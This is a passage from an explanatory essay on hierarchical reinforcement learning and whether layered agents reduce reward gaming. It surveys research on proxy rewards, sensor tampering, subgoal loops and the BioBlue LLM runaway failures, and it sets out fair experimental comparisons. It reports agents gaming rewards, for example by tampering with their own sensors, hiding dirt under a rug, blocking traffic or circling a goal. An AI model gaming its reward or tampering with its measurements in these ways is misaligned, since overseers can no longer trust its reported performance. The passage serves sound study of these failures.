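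Pihlakas proposes a similar reward for AI systems that penalises the squared distance from each target. If an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of water, then 20 of food and none of water gives the same plain total as 10 of each, but a penalty of 200 instead of 0. He acknowledges that careless aggregation could make gaming possible again. A shortfall of 10 on one measure gives a penalty of 100, but if the designer splits that measure into ten smaller ones, a shortfall of 1 on each gives a total penalty of only 10. An agent that can influence how its failures are spread across the measures can therefore make them look smaller.

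### Language models with a target in the prompt

Language-model agents usually get their targets as written instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could hold such targets over time. They ran each model repeatedly on several long tasks. In the homeostatic tasks, the model had to keep one or two numbers near their targets while random changes pushed them away. At every step it could read the current values and its reward, which fell if a number was too high or too low.

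Both models mostly succeeded with one target but failed systematically with two. They pushed one of the numbers far past its target, even though the two were independent and the models could have handled each separately. In their own account of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that one model consumed more at each step than at the step before. Sometimes a model stopped correcting one of the numbers and let it drift. Failures often followed a stretch of competent play, and the models rarely recovered.

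Pihlakas and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the models fall back on maximising when confused, or that they increasingly copy their own recent actions, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Copying could explain much of the behaviour, because a model that repeats its last increase will run away whatever its goal is. The runaway models were also losing the reward they could see, so this wasn't proxy gaming. The experiment does show that writing a set point into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will hold it. The thermostat's rule, applied to each number separately, would probably have passed the test. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

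### Biased and tampered sensors

A set point can't correct a poor choice of what to measure. A courier firm might hold its average delivery time at 30 minutes by delivering half its parcels in 10 minutes and the other half in 50. Even when the quantity is the right one, the agent depends on its sensor to measure it.

Suppose the speedometer in the earlier cruise control, with its gain of 50 and reference of 20 m/s, reads 4 m/s too high. On a level road, the car would settle at 19.6 m/s with an accurate speedometer. With the faulty one, the display settles at 19.7 m/s while the car travels at 15.7 m/s. The true speed is about 4 m/s too low, yet the error inside the loop is slightly smaller than before. The high gain that nearly cancels the effect of a hill makes this worse, because it lowers the true speed by 50/51 of the speedometer's error. Nothing inside the loop reveals the problem, so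 someone has to check the speed another way, such as with a roadside camera.

An agent that can influence its own sensor can also hit a target by tampering. Suppose the ten corrupted actions among the 1,000 now make the score show exactly the designer's target. If that target is 1.5, the closest ordinary action typically misses it by about 0.004, so an agent that wants the smallest possible error will tamper every time, because it is still maximising precision. A tolerance helps a little. If the agent picks at random among all actions that score between 1.4 and 1.6, it chooses from about 27 ordinary actions and the ten that tamper, and its expected true value is about −0.35. Keeping the sensor out of the agent's reach would help more than any choice of target.

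Beren Millidge makes a broader proposal in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), arguing that designers should use feedback to keep AI systems on course during recursive self-improvement (RSI). Engineers get a rocket to Mars by measuring and correcting its deviation along the way, rather than by launching it at a perfect angle, and he thinks designers could similarly start with roughly good values and keep correcting them. The main objection is again the dependence on measurement. One reader replied that nobody has a precise set point for good values or a reliable way to measure the distance from it, and that the quality of the feedback limits how well a controller can work.

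Millidge himself lists a defined target and adequate sensors among the requirements. He comes closest to an answer in his post when he calls for many different sensors, including behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and tools that examine a model's internal workings. This would help if the sensors fail independently. If one of three speedometers reads 4 m/s too high, a controller that uses the middle reading is unaffected. But if all three assume the same wrong wheel size, the middle reading is as wrong as the others.

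Layers can help here if an upper level has its own sensor. Suppose a car with the faulty speedometer follows another at 20 m/s, and its upper loop measures the gap by radar and receives the lead car's speed by radio. The car at first travels about 4 m/s too slowly, so the gap grows and the upper loop raises the speed reference. With an upper-loop gain of 0.5, the car is back at 20 m/s once the gap reaches about 28 m. The upper loop has corrected the speed without any information about the speedometer, but it has left a smaller problem, since the intended gap was 20 m. If the radar also read 8 m too high, it would show a gap of 28 m when the real one was 20 m. If it read 28 m too high, the real gap would be zero and the cars would touch.

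## Setting goals and rewards for the lower levels

An engineer builds a car's speed loop to hold whatever speed the upper loop sets, but the worker in a learning agent starts without the ability to meet the goals it is given. It learns to do whatever earns it reward, so someone has to decide what to reward. The main designs of hierarchical reinforcement learning differ in how much of the overall task's reward reaches the worker.

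### What each design pays for

Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, give the worker none of the task reward, a rule they call reward hiding. The worker earns a reward for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake, and earns nothing for achieving the manager's own goal in some other way. Under a second rule, information hiding, a worker knows its own subgoal but not its manager's.

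Dayan and Hinton tested their feudal design in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. The top manager covers the whole maze, each level below divides its region into quarters, and only the bottom level moves. An order is either a compass direction or an instruction to search the current region. The feudal agent started more slowly than a flat one because it wasted many moves while its workers learned to follow orders, but it later found the goal much faster. The pattern was similar when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the workers already knew how to get from region to region. They warn that they hardly tuned either agent. They also found a square where the feudal agent went north although south was better, which they attribute to how they had divided the maze.

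A feudal worker therefore has no incentive to exploit the task reward, but it also has no incentive to resist a bad order, such as one that sends a boat to the lagoon.

An earlier experiment shows why a designer might hide the task reward. Jameson (1990), in *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, built a two-level controller to balance a pole on a moving cart without hitting the end of the track. The upper level chose an angle for the pole, and the lower level earned reward for keeping the pole at that angle. The last stage of training succeeded in nine runs out of ten, while a comparable single-level controller succeeded in six out of thirty. Jameson then gave the lower level the same outside reward as the upper one, so its reward no longer depended on following the upper level's plans. With enough training, the lower level learned to cancel out those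 plans, which stopped having any noticeable effect and became "disturbances to be rejected".

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the upper level's reward for choosing an option is the discounted task reward that accumulates while the option runs. In the basic version, the designer supplies each option's complete policy, so the lower level doesn't learn and needs no reward. The upper level learns the best policy that those options can express. If the designer also lets it choose single actions, it can learn the best policy overall. But if the reward is faulty, that freedom makes it possible again for the agent to exploit the lagoon.

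*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) combines the two approaches. Its main example is a taxi that must fetch and deliver a passenger on a grid of 25 squares. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down a passenger in the wrong place. Fetching and delivering are subtasks, and both use a third subtask, navigation. Each worker receives the ordinary task reward while it runs, plus a pseudo-reward that depends on how its subtask ends. Dietterich usually set the pseudo-reward to 0 for reaching the subgoal and to a large penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else.

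MAXQ also limits what each worker can do. The navigation worker can't pick up or put down passengers, so it can never incur the penalty of 10. A restriction like this holds even if the designer gets the worker's reward wrong.

Most deep manager-worker systems, which use neural networks at both levels, return to the feudal idea. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, set out the usual formulas. The manager chooses a subgoal g every k steps and earns the task reward summed over those steps. At each step, the worker earns

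−distance(ψ(s′), g)

Here s′ is the new state, and ψ is a function, fixed in advance, that picks out the features that determine the reward. For a robot in a maze, ψ might keep the robot's position and drop its posture. The worker would then get the same reward for arriving upside down as for arriving upright.

Luo and colleagues describe two ways such systems fail. If the manager adapts too much to what the worker already does, the agent stays near its starting point. If the worker has to accept any subgoal, the manager may set subgoals the worker can't reach, and the worker learns little. Their remedy gives both levels an incentive to lower the ratio of the distance left at the end of a subtask to the distance at its start. Getting from 10 metres away to 3 scores 0.3, which is better than getting from 5 to 2, which scores 0.4. A manager could improve this ratio by setting only subgoals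 the worker would reach anyway, so the task reward still needs enough weight to prevent that.

### Every subgoal reward is a new proxy

There are two ways a worker can earn its subgoal reward without advancing the overall goal. It may satisfy the measure without reaching the state the manager chose, like the robot on its back, or it may reach that state when the manager should have chosen another. Better measurement helps only with the first problem.

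Sutton and Barto's textbook has warned since 1998 that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find ways to reach them without achieving the real goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) cite this warning and a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving closer to a destination learned to ride in circles around the destination.

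If the cyclist earns 1 point for every metre gained and loses nothing for metres lost, a loop that goes 5 metres closer and 5 metres back earns 5 points every time. If the cyclist also loses 1 point for each metre lost, the loop earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to build progress rewards on this principle without changing the ranking of policies, and the set-point reward of Keramati and Gutkin works in a similar way. But the method preserves the ranking set by a task reward when the designer adds a bonus for progress. A feudal worker has no separate task reward, because its only reward is for the subgoal.

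### Two doors

A layered agent can do badly even when its workers reach every subgoal in the intended way. Suppose a robot has to get from the left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand room through one of two doors, and each step carries a penalty of 1. One worker's subgoal is to leave the left-hand room, and a second worker's is to reach the goal.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to goal | Total |
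|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the pseudo-reward is 0 at either door, the first worker scores −3 by going through the near door and −5 by going through the far one, so it takes the near door. The second worker then takes the shortest route from there, which is 12 steps. Neither worker can improve its own score, but the whole journey takes 15 steps, compared with 9 through the far door.

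Dietterich, who illustrates the problem with a similar maze, calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each level's policy is the best one given the policies of the levels below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best of all the policies the hierarchy can express, and here it uses the far door. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality, which is the weaker property.

The designer can close the gap by setting the pseudo-reward at each door to the value of being there, which is −12 at the near door and −4 at the far one. The first worker's totals become −15 and −9, so it takes the far door. Approximate values also work, as long as the far door's value is more than 2 higher than the near door's.

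An agent can also learn these values. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed that it guess the values, solve the subtasks, recalculate each exit's value from the solutions, and repeat. If the guesses start at 0, the robot takes the near door in the first round, but that round also reveals the values −12 and −4, so the robot takes the far door in the second. Dean and Lin proved that the method reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, though solving the whole hierarchy repeatedly may take as long as training a flat agent. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes have the parent add a subsidy to the child's reward. The far door saves the parent 8 steps, so the parent could offer the first worker a subsidy of up to 8 for using it, and any subsidy above 2 would change the worker's choice.

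Dietterich accepted recursive optimality because a worker that ignores what comes next is easier to reuse. If the goal moves beside the near door, a worker trained on −12 and −4 has to learn new values, while one that leaves by the nearest door needs no retraining.

These repairs fix a real flaw when the top-level measure is right, but if that measure is a faulty proxy, they make the workers better at maximizing it. Exit values and subsidies come from the reward that the top level expects, so they would direct the boat's worker towards the lagoon. The closer a layered agent gets to the best policy for its top-level reward, the more it behaves like a well-trained flat agent, including by gaming the reward.

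Dietterich also found it easy to define subtasks that loop forever. Suppose the second worker's subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room, and both count as success. A robot that has just come through the near door is 12 steps from the goal but only one step from the door, so it goes back out. The first worker then brings it in again. Both workers succeed every time, but the robot never reaches the goal. Counting only the goal as success fixes this, but Dietterich notes that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

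The two levels fail in different ways in this loop, although it looks like the boat's. The second worker is gaming its reward, because it earns more by leaving than by crossing the room. The agent as a whole is stuck, because its top-level reward falls by 1 with every step. Diagnosing a layered agent therefore requires comparing how much reward the actual and intended behaviour earn at each level.

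### When means count as ends

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small reward for a step on the way to a goal can ruin the result. Their example has three states, which a delivery van can illustrate. The van spends an average of 100 time steps on the road, which earns nothing. It then spends one time step passing a depot gate, which earns −1, and one making the delivery, which earns 100, before returning to the road. A full round takes 102 time steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per time step. The van can also wait at the gate, which earns −1 per time step and is the worst it can do.

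Suppose the designer rewards the van with 5 for each step it spends at the gate and gets everything else right. A full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while waiting at the gate earns 5 per step. The best policy for this proxy is to drive to the gate and stay there. Any gate reward above about 0.99, or 1 percent of the reward for a delivery, has the same effect.

The general result concerns proxies that mix a state's reward with its value, which is how much more reward than average the agent can expect from that state onwards. Apart from shifts and changes of scale, such a proxy is

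proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β, the degree of mixing, is above 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the best policy for the proxy is the worst possible one for the true reward if the final reward is large enough and the agent can earn it rarely enough. In the van's case, a β of just over 0.02 is sufficient. Relative to the road, the gate has a value of about 97 and the delivery point about 99, because a van at the gate is one step from delivering. But the van can be at the gate at every step and at the delivery point only about once in 102.

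They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states lead towards high rewards and are easy to occupy repeatedly, but their own reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments, but leave a general proof to later work.

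Such mixtures are common. Designers often reward progress deliberately because it speeds up learning. Systems that learn a reward from human choices can also pick up the mixture by accident. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, and the usual learning method treats that preference as a sign of immediate reward. The paper proves that if people compare single moves in this way, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant (β = 1). Longer clips give a mixture. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

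A subgoal reward is designed to reward a means to the goal. The van both receives the reward at the gate and decides when to leave, but a layered agent can separate these roles as a safeguard. If a worker receives the gate reward while its manager receives only the true reward, the manager loses 1 for every step spent at the gate, so it has an incentive to order the delivery. This is a good argument for separate rewards, but Marklund and colleagues did not study layered agents, and experiments are needed to test whether a learned manager escapes such traps.

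The safeguard also fails if the designer adds the subgoal reward to the manager's own reward to speed up training, or if the manager's reward comes from human comparisons and already contains that mixture. The worker may also exploit the reward for its own subtask. Suppose it earns 0.9 for every step within a metre of the gate, and 1 for reaching the gate, which ends the subtask. If it has 20 steps, it can earn 18 by staying just short of the gate. Giving a single reward on arrival would remove that incentive, and so would a penalty for distance like the one Luo and colleagues use.

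### Writing a reward for each level

People often want to control how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, ask whether designers can express these preferences better with a separate reward for each level. A flat reward depends on the current state and action. Their high-level reward also depends on the previous subtask and the one about to start, and their low-level reward depends on the subtask in progress.

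Rewards that take the previous subtask as an input can provably express instructions that no flat reward can. Suppose a robot can arrive in exactly the same state after subtask A or subtask B, and its owner wants C after A and D after B. A flat reward has to be the same in both cases, because the state and the available actions are the same. A reward that depends on the previous subtask can differ between them. The proof assumes that the state doesn't record the previous subtask. If it did, a flat reward could express this instruction too.

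The experiments used three simulated tasks:

- In Rescue World, a robot delivers supplies. It should finish one type before starting the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying something.
- In iTHOR, a household simulator, a robot moves apples and eggs to a sink. It should alternate between them, and keep away from a stool when handling eggs.
- In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad and should chop the ingredients in a set order.

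GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote the reward code from instructions in plain English. It produced 24 flat rewards and 24 sets of layered rewards for each task. The researchers discarded code with errors and policies that failed to complete the task, then counted how many of the remaining policies followed the instructions perfectly. In a separate test, experts wrote the rewards.

| Task | GPT-4o, flat | GPT-4o, layered | Experts, flat | Experts, layered |
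|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 12.50% | 69.23% | 0% | 80% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 62.50% | 0% | 100% |
| Kitchen | 10.00% | 92.86% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages come from small samples. The 69.23 percent, for example, is 9 out of 13 policies. Thirty people also watched videos from Rescue World or Kitchen, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how well the agents followed the instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. In Rescue World, the average overall rating was 4.64 for the layered rewards and 3.46 for the flat ones. For the chopping order in Kitchen, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

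The expert-written rewards help explain the gap. In Rescue World and iTHOR, even experts couldn't write a flat reward that captured the required order, because the state did not record the previous delivery. In Kitchen they could, and the two kinds of reward did equally well. GPT-4o struggled there because the flat reward needed intricate code to infer from coordinates what the agent was chopping. A stronger model might well close the gap in Kitchen, but closing it in the other two environments would require changing the state.

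Both arms of the study trained two-level agents. In the flat arm, the researchers added the same flat reward to both levels' existing rewards. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the reward's form, and it can't show whether a layered agent does better than one without layers.

Qian and colleagues' study also mainly tests fidelity to instructions. The human ratings and hand-written scoring rules are true measures, since training on GPT-4o's rewards used neither. But the study did not test whether longer or more intensive training would make the rewards diverge from these measures. One result does resemble harm from a proxy. In iTHOR, agents with only the task reward averaged −23.38 on the instruction about the stool, while those with GPT-4o's flat reward averaged −35.20, so trying to reward the instruction made them worse at following it.

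### Feedback level by level

People can also judge an agent's output at each level. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that people can't reliably judge very long outputs. A rater who can't assess a 4,000-word essay made up of 20 arguments may still be able to assess one 200-word argument, or an outline of all 20. Yan and Lipton therefore study an agent whose upper level chooses the arguments and whose lower level writes them out.

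They prove that if raters give numerical scores, scoring the passages is enough. The upper level learns from each passage's total score, and the losses from imperfect passages add up instead of multiplying. If raters can only say which of two outputs is better, scoring passages may not be enough. Comparing two versions of the same argument doesn't show whether a different argument would have been better, so raters may have to compare outlines as well.

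They can do this with the agent's current writing in mind, or they can imagine that every argument is perfectly written. The second is easier but introduces a bias, because the real passages will be worse than that. In the paper's analysis, the part of the error that depends on passage comparisons falls with the square root of the number of comparisons in the first case, but only with the fourth root in the second. Halving it would therefore take four times as many comparisons in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second.

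The worker's reward in this design resembles the one in MAXQ. The worker receives the score for its passage, plus a bonus if the passage ends at the point in the argument that the upper level set. The bonus is at least twice the highest score the whole essay could earn, so elegant phrasing can't make up for failing to reach that point.

Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the result can only be as good as the available subgoals allow, and they assume people can supply these subgoals. Their proof for numerical scores also assumes that the quality of the whole equals the sum of its parts' scores. Under that assumption, twenty persuasive passages that contradict each other would get full marks, and a rater who reads one at a time would not notice the contradictions. Approving a language model's work step by step carries a similar risk.

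### When learned layers disappear

A designer who can't supply good subgoals can instead let the agent learn its own options. The best-known method, option-critic (Bacon et al., 2017), trains the options' policies and stopping rules together to raise the task return. That objective doesn't require the agent to keep its layers. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that options trained this way tend to disappear, because single actions are enough for an optimal policy.

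*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways a hierarchical agent can collapse into an effectively flat one. In one, every option shrinks to a single action, so the upper level makes a new choice at every step. In the other, one option never ends and covers the whole task.

The stopping rule helps to explain both. It ends an option when continuing is worth less than handing control back. An upper level that always picks the best option could pick the current one again, so handing control back is never worse than continuing. Small errors in the estimates are therefore enough to end an option early. The second form has a different cause. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), only the best option in a given state gets updated, so it keeps improving while the others don't, until it dominates the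 task.

Harb and colleagues proposed one remedy, a deliberation cost, which requires a new option to beat the current one by some margin. With a margin of 0.5, an agent whose current option is worth 10 won't switch to one worth 10.3. Too large a margin could cause the second form of collapse, because the agent would hardly ever switch. *The Termination Critic* (2019) separates the stopping rule from the reward and trains it to make the place where an option ends more predictable. This kept the options from collapsing into the same policy, even though they all pursued the same reward.

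Even when several options survive, the benefit may not come from layering. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) reports that adding options to an option-critic agent improved its performance without improving the individual options. The extra options worked as spares. About 60 percent of single options were what the paper calls necrotic, roughly meaning dead in a given state, regardless of how many the agent had. But the chance that all of them were dead in the same state fell from 59 percent to 4 percent as the number grew. Adding options helped just as much when the researchers forced every option to end after one step, which removes the longer time scale.

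Layers can still help an agent learn. In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) removed the advantages of better exploration and of generalising between situations. Their layered agents still outperformed flat ones because they could trace a reward back over many steps at once. This helps an agent learn from whatever reward it has, including a faulty one.

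Anyone evaluating an agent with learned options should check how long the options last and how much of the time each one runs. If they last one step on average, or if one of them runs for 98 percent of the task, the agent has the same opportunities and incentives to game its reward as a flat agent.

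## Testing a layered agent against a flat one

Once a layered agent works, its designer can find out whether the layers reduce gaming by training a flat agent on the same task and comparing the two. Many comparisons are hard to interpret because the layered agent also had better information, more practice or a better reward. A fair test has four parts:

1. Write down the true measure before training, and keep it out of training.
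2. Give both agents the same information, skills and training budget.
3. Train both at several strengths of optimisation, from weak to strong.
4. Include a flat agent with a cheaper remedy, such as a penalty for a known exploit.

### Writing down the true measure

A designer who picks the measure after seeing the results can often find one on which the layered agent wins. The choice of measure matters a lot in NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a large dungeon to recover an amulet. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, trained layered and flat agents on the game's score for 30 billion steps, and their layered agent scored highest. But Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) that an agent can raise that score without limit by staying on the first level and killing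 weak enemies as they appear. A higher score could come from going deeper or from killing those enemies more efficiently, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

Matthews and colleagues rewarded their agents for revealing new parts of the map instead. The map is finite, so an agent has to go deeper to keep earning rewards. They also recorded how often each agent reached certain landmarks, which is much closer to a true measure than the score is. Reaching a landmark earned no reward of its own. Their layered agent found the entrance to one side branch, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent.

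### Matching information, skills and budget

Henaff and colleagues set a good example for the second part of the test. Their layered agent has options with rewards of their own, such as one for gaining health, and an upper level that learns from the task reward. They compared it with three other agents:

- a flat agent with the task reward only
- a flat agent with a weighted sum of the task reward and the option rewards, using the best weights from a search
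- a layered agent with the task reward only

In one small game, the agent must fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple whenever its health runs low. The three comparison agents levelled off at about five kills, while the full layered agent kept improving. In another game, the agent can collect gold for a while but should leave by the stairs before time runs out. The full layered agent came close to the best possible score of 28, and the others scored between 20 and 23.

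The comparison of four agents shows that neither the layers nor the extra rewards were enough alone. Comparing only the full layered agent with the plain flat one would have made the layers seem solely responsible for the difference. However, the weaker agents were stuck, so these games are not evidence about proxy gaming.

The flat agent with extra rewards was still at a disadvantage because the weights on those rewards were fixed, while the upper level of the layered agent could switch from fighting to healing as the situation changed. Matthews and colleagues describe their layered method as a way to tune these bonuses automatically during play. A stricter test would include a flat agent whose health bonus rises when its health is low.

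Other studies have matched the agents closely, with mixed results. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), the upper level gives an instruction in words every eight steps to a lower level that has already learned to follow instructions. The flat agent had the same data, including the expert's actions and the instructions, but learned only the simpler tasks, while the layered agent also learned the harder ones. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023), the flat agent differed from the layered agent's upper level only where it had to. The two performed about equally well on average across eight tasks, with the layered agent slightly ahead more often.

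The training budget can be measured in steps or hours. On NetHack, the flat agent that Henaff and colleagues used processed 50,000 steps per second and their layered agent 43,000, but four older layered methods processed between 55 and 1,200. A test with equal hours would therefore be far harder on the older methods than one with equal steps. The budget should also include any time spent training the options beforehand.

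### Varying the strength of optimisation

An agent that seems safe after light training may start gaming after more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained flat agents on nine faulty proxies and scored them on the true reward. They varied network size, training length, action precision and observation quality.

In one simulation, the agent controls some of the cars that join a motorway from a ramp. The goal is short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the average journey took much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

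The change from merging to blocking was sudden. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, and found one with four of the nine proxies. Results from small networks would have given little warning. Neither would the correlation between proxy and true reward, because it stayed positive in most cases of hacking. Pan and colleagues also tested several automatic detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

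The other ways of strengthening the agent had similar effects. In an Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues made the controls coarser by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. With finer controls, the proxy stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. More capable agents did not always do worse, though. When the proxy in the Atari game rewarded long survival with little shooting, larger networks also earned more of the true reward.

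The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work on language models in which the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably with optimisation. This pressure also arises outside training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that is rare in a model's ordinary output can become common once a system selects outputs by their score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 wrongly gets top marks from the grader. A system that picks the best of 10 answers will choose such an answer about 1 percent of the time, and one that picks the best of 1,000 will do so about 63 percent of the time.

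This matters here because layers can make an agent a weaker optimiser. An upper level that chooses among five options every 50 steps has coarse control, like the car with rounded accelerations. It may game less because it can't pursue the proxy as well. Suppose a fully trained flat agent scores 100 on the proxy and 40 on the true measure, and a layered agent scores 80 and 60. If the flat agent also had a true score of 60 earlier in training, when its proxy score was 80, then stopping its training at that point would have worked just as well as adding layers.

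The designer should therefore save both agents at many points during training and plot each saved version's true score against its proxy score. Layers help if the layered agent has a higher true score than the flat one at the same proxy score, and if this still holds when both are trained as hard as they will be in use. None of the layered experiments described here included this comparison, so they can't settle whether layers reduce gaming under strong optimisation.

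### Giving the flat agent a cheaper remedy

Even if a layered agent beats an ordinary flat one, a small change to the flat agent's reward might work just as well. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests such a change on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot has 40 steps to carry four patches of dirt to a bin, one at a time, on a grid of 25 squares. It can also hide dirt under a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty, which starts at 20 and reaches 24 if the robot picks up or covers all the dirt. The true measure is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

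Osei trained a flat agent on changes in the sensor's count. It covered two patches of dirt, delivered none, and finished with a count of 23. Osei then trained another flat agent with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. This agent also finished with a count of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two patches.

The penalty works because of a simple identity. A patch that no longer looks dirty is either in the bin, under a rug or still on the robot, so

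rise in sensor count = deliveries + penalised events

If the designer stops the robot after K penalised events, the number of deliveries is at least the rise in the count minus K. Osei proved this but did not train an agent with such a limit.

The identity also means that the rise in the count minus the penalised events equals the true measure. Osei never gave the agent the true reward, but the penalty supplied the information that the sensor lacked. The designer could set this penalty because both ways of cheating were known and detectable. A comparison with a layered agent should give both agents this information. The layered agent could, for example, get it through a manager that never orders the robot to cover dirt.

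The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the number of deliveries fell back towards the first agent's, so the demonstrations seem to have been important. Osei also used only one layout and reports a single final run for each agent. The second agent still incurred one penalised event without covering anything, so it ended the run carrying a patch. It may have run out of time, but the paper's statement that the gaming disappeared entirely is too strong.

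A penalty like Osei's requires knowing the exploit in advance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead proposes training flat agents against a set of plausible proxies that are all sufficiently correlated with the true reward. An agent trained this way gains less from an error in only one proxy. A designer who can't list the exploits could use this method as the simpler remedy in the test.

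### Where the gains from hierarchy come from

When a layered agent outperforms a flat one, the designer needs to know which part of it caused the improvement. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the possible causes using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of the way, and push a small block to a target, in the open in one task and in a maze in another. Three layered methods performed well, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

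Nachum and colleagues tested four common explanations for this difference.

| Possible benefit of layers | Did it matter? |
|---|---|
| Learning from stretches of several steps | Yes, but a flat agent can do this too |
| Exploring in stretches of several steps | Yes, and it also helps flat agents |
| Learning with meaningful actions, such as "go there" instead of joint forces | No |
| Exploring with meaningful actions | Yes, and it also helps flat agents |

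To separate the effect of layers on learning from their effect on exploration, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the layered one. The shadow agent took 30 percent of its training data from the layered agent's experience and the rest from its own. It performed about as well as the layered agent on three of the tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided that it learned from rewards added up over a few steps. If layers made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have lagged well behind even with this data. Flat agents that used the same multi-step rewards without the layered agent's data failed, so the data was essential.

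Nachum and colleagues then replaced the layered agent's exploration with two simpler methods. The first trains one policy on the task and another on reaching random places, and switches between them every few steps. The second trains five policies on the task and switches between them at random. Each method matched the layered agent on three of the four tasks. Neither is strictly flat, because each has several policies, but no policy sets targets for another. Both methods and the layered agent worked better when each policy had its own network.

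Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from better exploration, which didn't require layers. A test of whether layers prevent gaming should include a flat agent that explores as well as the layered one.

### Later work on the same question

Matthews and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. The upper level of their NetHack agent weights five rewards, including the one for new parts of the map and others for food, armour and experience. The lower level acts to maximise the weighted sum. The layered agent learned more slowly than the flat ones at first, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and was still ahead at 40 billion.

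Matthews and colleagues attribute the layered agent's advantage to exploration, partly because they ruled out a common explanation, that the upper level plans further ahead. They tested that explanation by changing the upper level's discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, an agent mostly considers rewards within about 100 steps, and with 0.9995 within about 2,000. The change made little difference to the layered agent, which beat a flat agent with a factor of 0.9995 even when its own factor was close to 0.99.

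Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) points out that layered agents also do better when they learn from a fixed set of recorded data, where they can't explore. A leading method of this kind learns its values from single steps, so multi-step rewards don't explain its success either. The experiments by de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, which also removed the exploration advantage, support the same conclusion.

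*On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) found that layers can help an agent transfer skills to new tasks, which Nachum and colleagues didn't test. Layered agents trained on several tasks did better than flat ones both on those tasks and on similar new ones. Designers therefore have a good reason to use layers in an agent that will face many related tasks, whatever the effect on gaming.

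### When the layers add exploits

Layers can also give an agent more to exploit. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents practise inside a learned simulation of their environment, called a world model. The layered agent did no better than a flat one in any of four environments, and sometimes did worse. The paper's main explanation is that the upper level exploited mistakes in its own simulation.

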